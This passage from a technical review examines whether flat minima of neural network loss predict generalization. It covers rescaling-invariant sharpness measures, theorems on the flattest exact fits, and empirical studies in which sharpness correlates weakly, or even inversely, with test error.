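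To remove the effect of rescaling, they set each unit's incoming weights to length one, write a_j for its outgoing weight, and minimize the trace over all rescalings. A ReLU unit whose incoming weights are multiplied by α and whose outgoing weight is divided by α contributes about α²/2 + a_j²d/(2α²) to the trace, because the average squared activation is ½ and the average squared input length is d. The minimum over α is |a_j|√d, so the lowest trace of the whole network is about √d times the sum of the |a_j|.

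Some networks fit the data exactly even though their hidden units point away from the directions that determine the labels. To such a network the labels look almost like random noise, so it needs large outgoing weights to fit them. Vardhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its trace after the best possible rescaling is still about n^(c/(c+1)) times a lower bound that holds for all exact fits. For ReLU and 10,000 examples, this ratio is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. So rescaling can make any good solution arbitrarily sharp, as Dinh and colleagues showed, but it cannot make these bad solutions as flat as the flattest ones.

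The flattest exact fits predict well, according to another theorem. The test loss is the target's average square plus the output's average square, minus twice the average product of target and output. Flatness limits the size of the outgoing weights, so the output's average square is at most about the target's. Fitting the training data makes the average product about equal to the target's average square, so the test loss is near zero.

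The theorem has strong assumptions:

- The standard deviation of the label noise must be below about 1/√(mn), where m is the number of hidden units. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 units this is about 0.0007, for labels of order 1.
- A small network of the same type must approximate the target function with similar accuracy.
- The outgoing weights must satisfy a bound with a specific leading constant, which is stricter than having a trace within some constant factor of the lowest.
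- The bound on the excess test loss can shrink slowly. If the noise is smaller than 1/√(mn) by a factor of n^0.1, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge a more basic gap. Their theorems hold with high probability for one network at a time, but training sets the hidden weights using the data, and they have no bound that covers all the networks it might produce. They also know of no algorithm that provably reaches the flattest solutions in this setting.

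The experiments fixed the hidden weights at various angles to the true directions and computed the flattest outgoing weights. When the target was a sum of several single-direction functions, flatter solutions predicted better for every activation. This did not hold for ReLU networks with a single relevant direction, or for a target that depended on half the input dimensions.

In other settings, some of the flattest solutions predict badly. Vardhan and colleagues cite examples constructed by Wen and colleagues (2023) and Schliserman and colleagues (2025). Both rely on inputs that take only two values per coordinate, which the Gaussian assumption excludes.

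### Sharpness measures that ignore rescaling

Experiments on trained networks need a measure that does not change under rescaling. Adaptive sharpness perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, which amounts to multiplying each Hessian entry by the absolute values of the two weights involved. On the curve uv = 1 of the two-weight model, all four entries become 1, so the adaptive sharpness is 2 at every minimum. It therefore does not depend on how balanced the weights are, and any differences in it must have another cause.

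Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) show in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that adaptive sharpness is also unaffected by the length of normalized weights. In classification, adaptive sharpness still falls to zero as the outputs grow, so they also test a version that normalizes the outputs.

Relative flatness similarly combines products of last-layer weights with the corresponding Hessian traces. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks. A more general approach measures the distance between two settings of the weights by how much the network's predictions differ. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits Kristiadi and colleagues (2023) with showing that any measure becomes independent of the parametrization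 if one states the notion of distance and transforms it correctly.

Two further measures depart more from the usual idea of flatness. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) divides the Hessian eigenvalues of one layer by their sum and measures how uneven they are. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so the result does not change. But the division also removes the overall amount of curvature, so eigenvalues of 600, 600 and 600 count as flatter than 10, 1 and 1. The paper reports that the measure correlates strongly with generalization.

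Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose the soft rank of the Hessian, the sum of s/(s + λ) over its eigenvalues s, where λ is the weight decay strength. It roughly counts the directions with curvature above λ. In the two-weight model with λ = 0.01, it is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1), although the second minimum is much sharper. With many training examples, the expected gap between test and training loss approaches the soft rank divided by the number of examples, provided that the model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies and its errors are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output. The predicted probabilities of large networks trained on limited data often don't match actual frequencies.

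### Does sharpness predict test error?

Sharpness did not reliably predict test error even after the effect of rescaling was removed. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed the rank correlation between test error and adaptive sharpness, a measure that rescaling does not change. The correlation is 1 if both order the models identically and −1 if the orders are opposite. It was near zero or negative for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and it never exceeded 0.04 for 50 language models that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning. Among image classifiers fine-tuned from a single pretrained model, flatter ones did worse on shifted data.

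They also trained 200 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness predicted test error well among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but the correlation across all the networks they kept was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the outputs. Čović and colleagues' correlations within each optimizer fit this pattern.

Andriushchenko and colleagues use diagonal linear networks to explain part of the failure. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is small for sparse solutions. Worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient, which is small when the coefficients are spread out. Which measure predicts test error therefore depends on whether the true solution is sparse.

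More recent work finds cases where the better networks are sharper. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds per method. One method was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks flat minima by taking its gradients at nearby points with higher loss.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness (higher means sharper) |
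|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

Part of this difference may come from the training loss rather than the quality of the functions. Curvature vanishes as the classification loss approaches zero, and the networks trained with augmentation fitted the training images less completely. Mason-Williams and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with two rings of points. Networks trained on rings that were closer together were sharper, although all the networks classified the test points perfectly.

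Sharpness predicts generalization better when combined with a measure of complexity, such as the size of the weights or of the network's outputs. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take pairs of models in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and count how often that model still has the larger gap between test and training loss. By chance, this would happen about 50% of the time.

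For ResNet-18 without batch normalization, Hessian trace and weight norm gave a rate of 49.5%. Replacing the trace with the average loss increase under random changes of about half each weight's size cut the rate to 3.4%. With output size as the complexity measure, it stayed at or below 6.6% even when networks with different architectures, optimizers or datasets were pooled. The rate of about 30% for one network, a WideResNet without batch normalization, remained unexplained.

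These results don't show that the flattening described in earlier sections improves predictions, because the theorems there concern curvature at a point, whereas Cheng and colleagues' successful measure uses large perturbations. Output size may also predict the gap partly because the usual classification loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

### What a flatter minimum implies

The recovery theorems apply to the flattest of all exact fits, but the usual guarantee for gradient descent is only that sharpness stays below 2/η. Whether flatter minima compute different functions therefore depends on the measure of flatness and the setting.

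| Finding | What one may infer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sharpness fell because layers became balanced | The function and its test error are the same, if the weights moved only along the symmetry |
| Ordinary sharpness fell in a network with normalization | Possibly only that the weights grew |
| Spherical sharpness fell | The function has probably changed, but test error can go either way |
| A matrix model reached the lowest trace, with enough random measurements | It has recovered the true matrix, exactly or approximately |
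| One classifier has lower adaptive sharpness than another | Little about test error, unless the two had similar training |

A direct check is to compare the two networks' outputs on inputs outside the training set. If the outputs agree everywhere, the flattening only changed the parametrization. If they differ, test data are needed to determine which network predicts better, unless one of the theorems applies.
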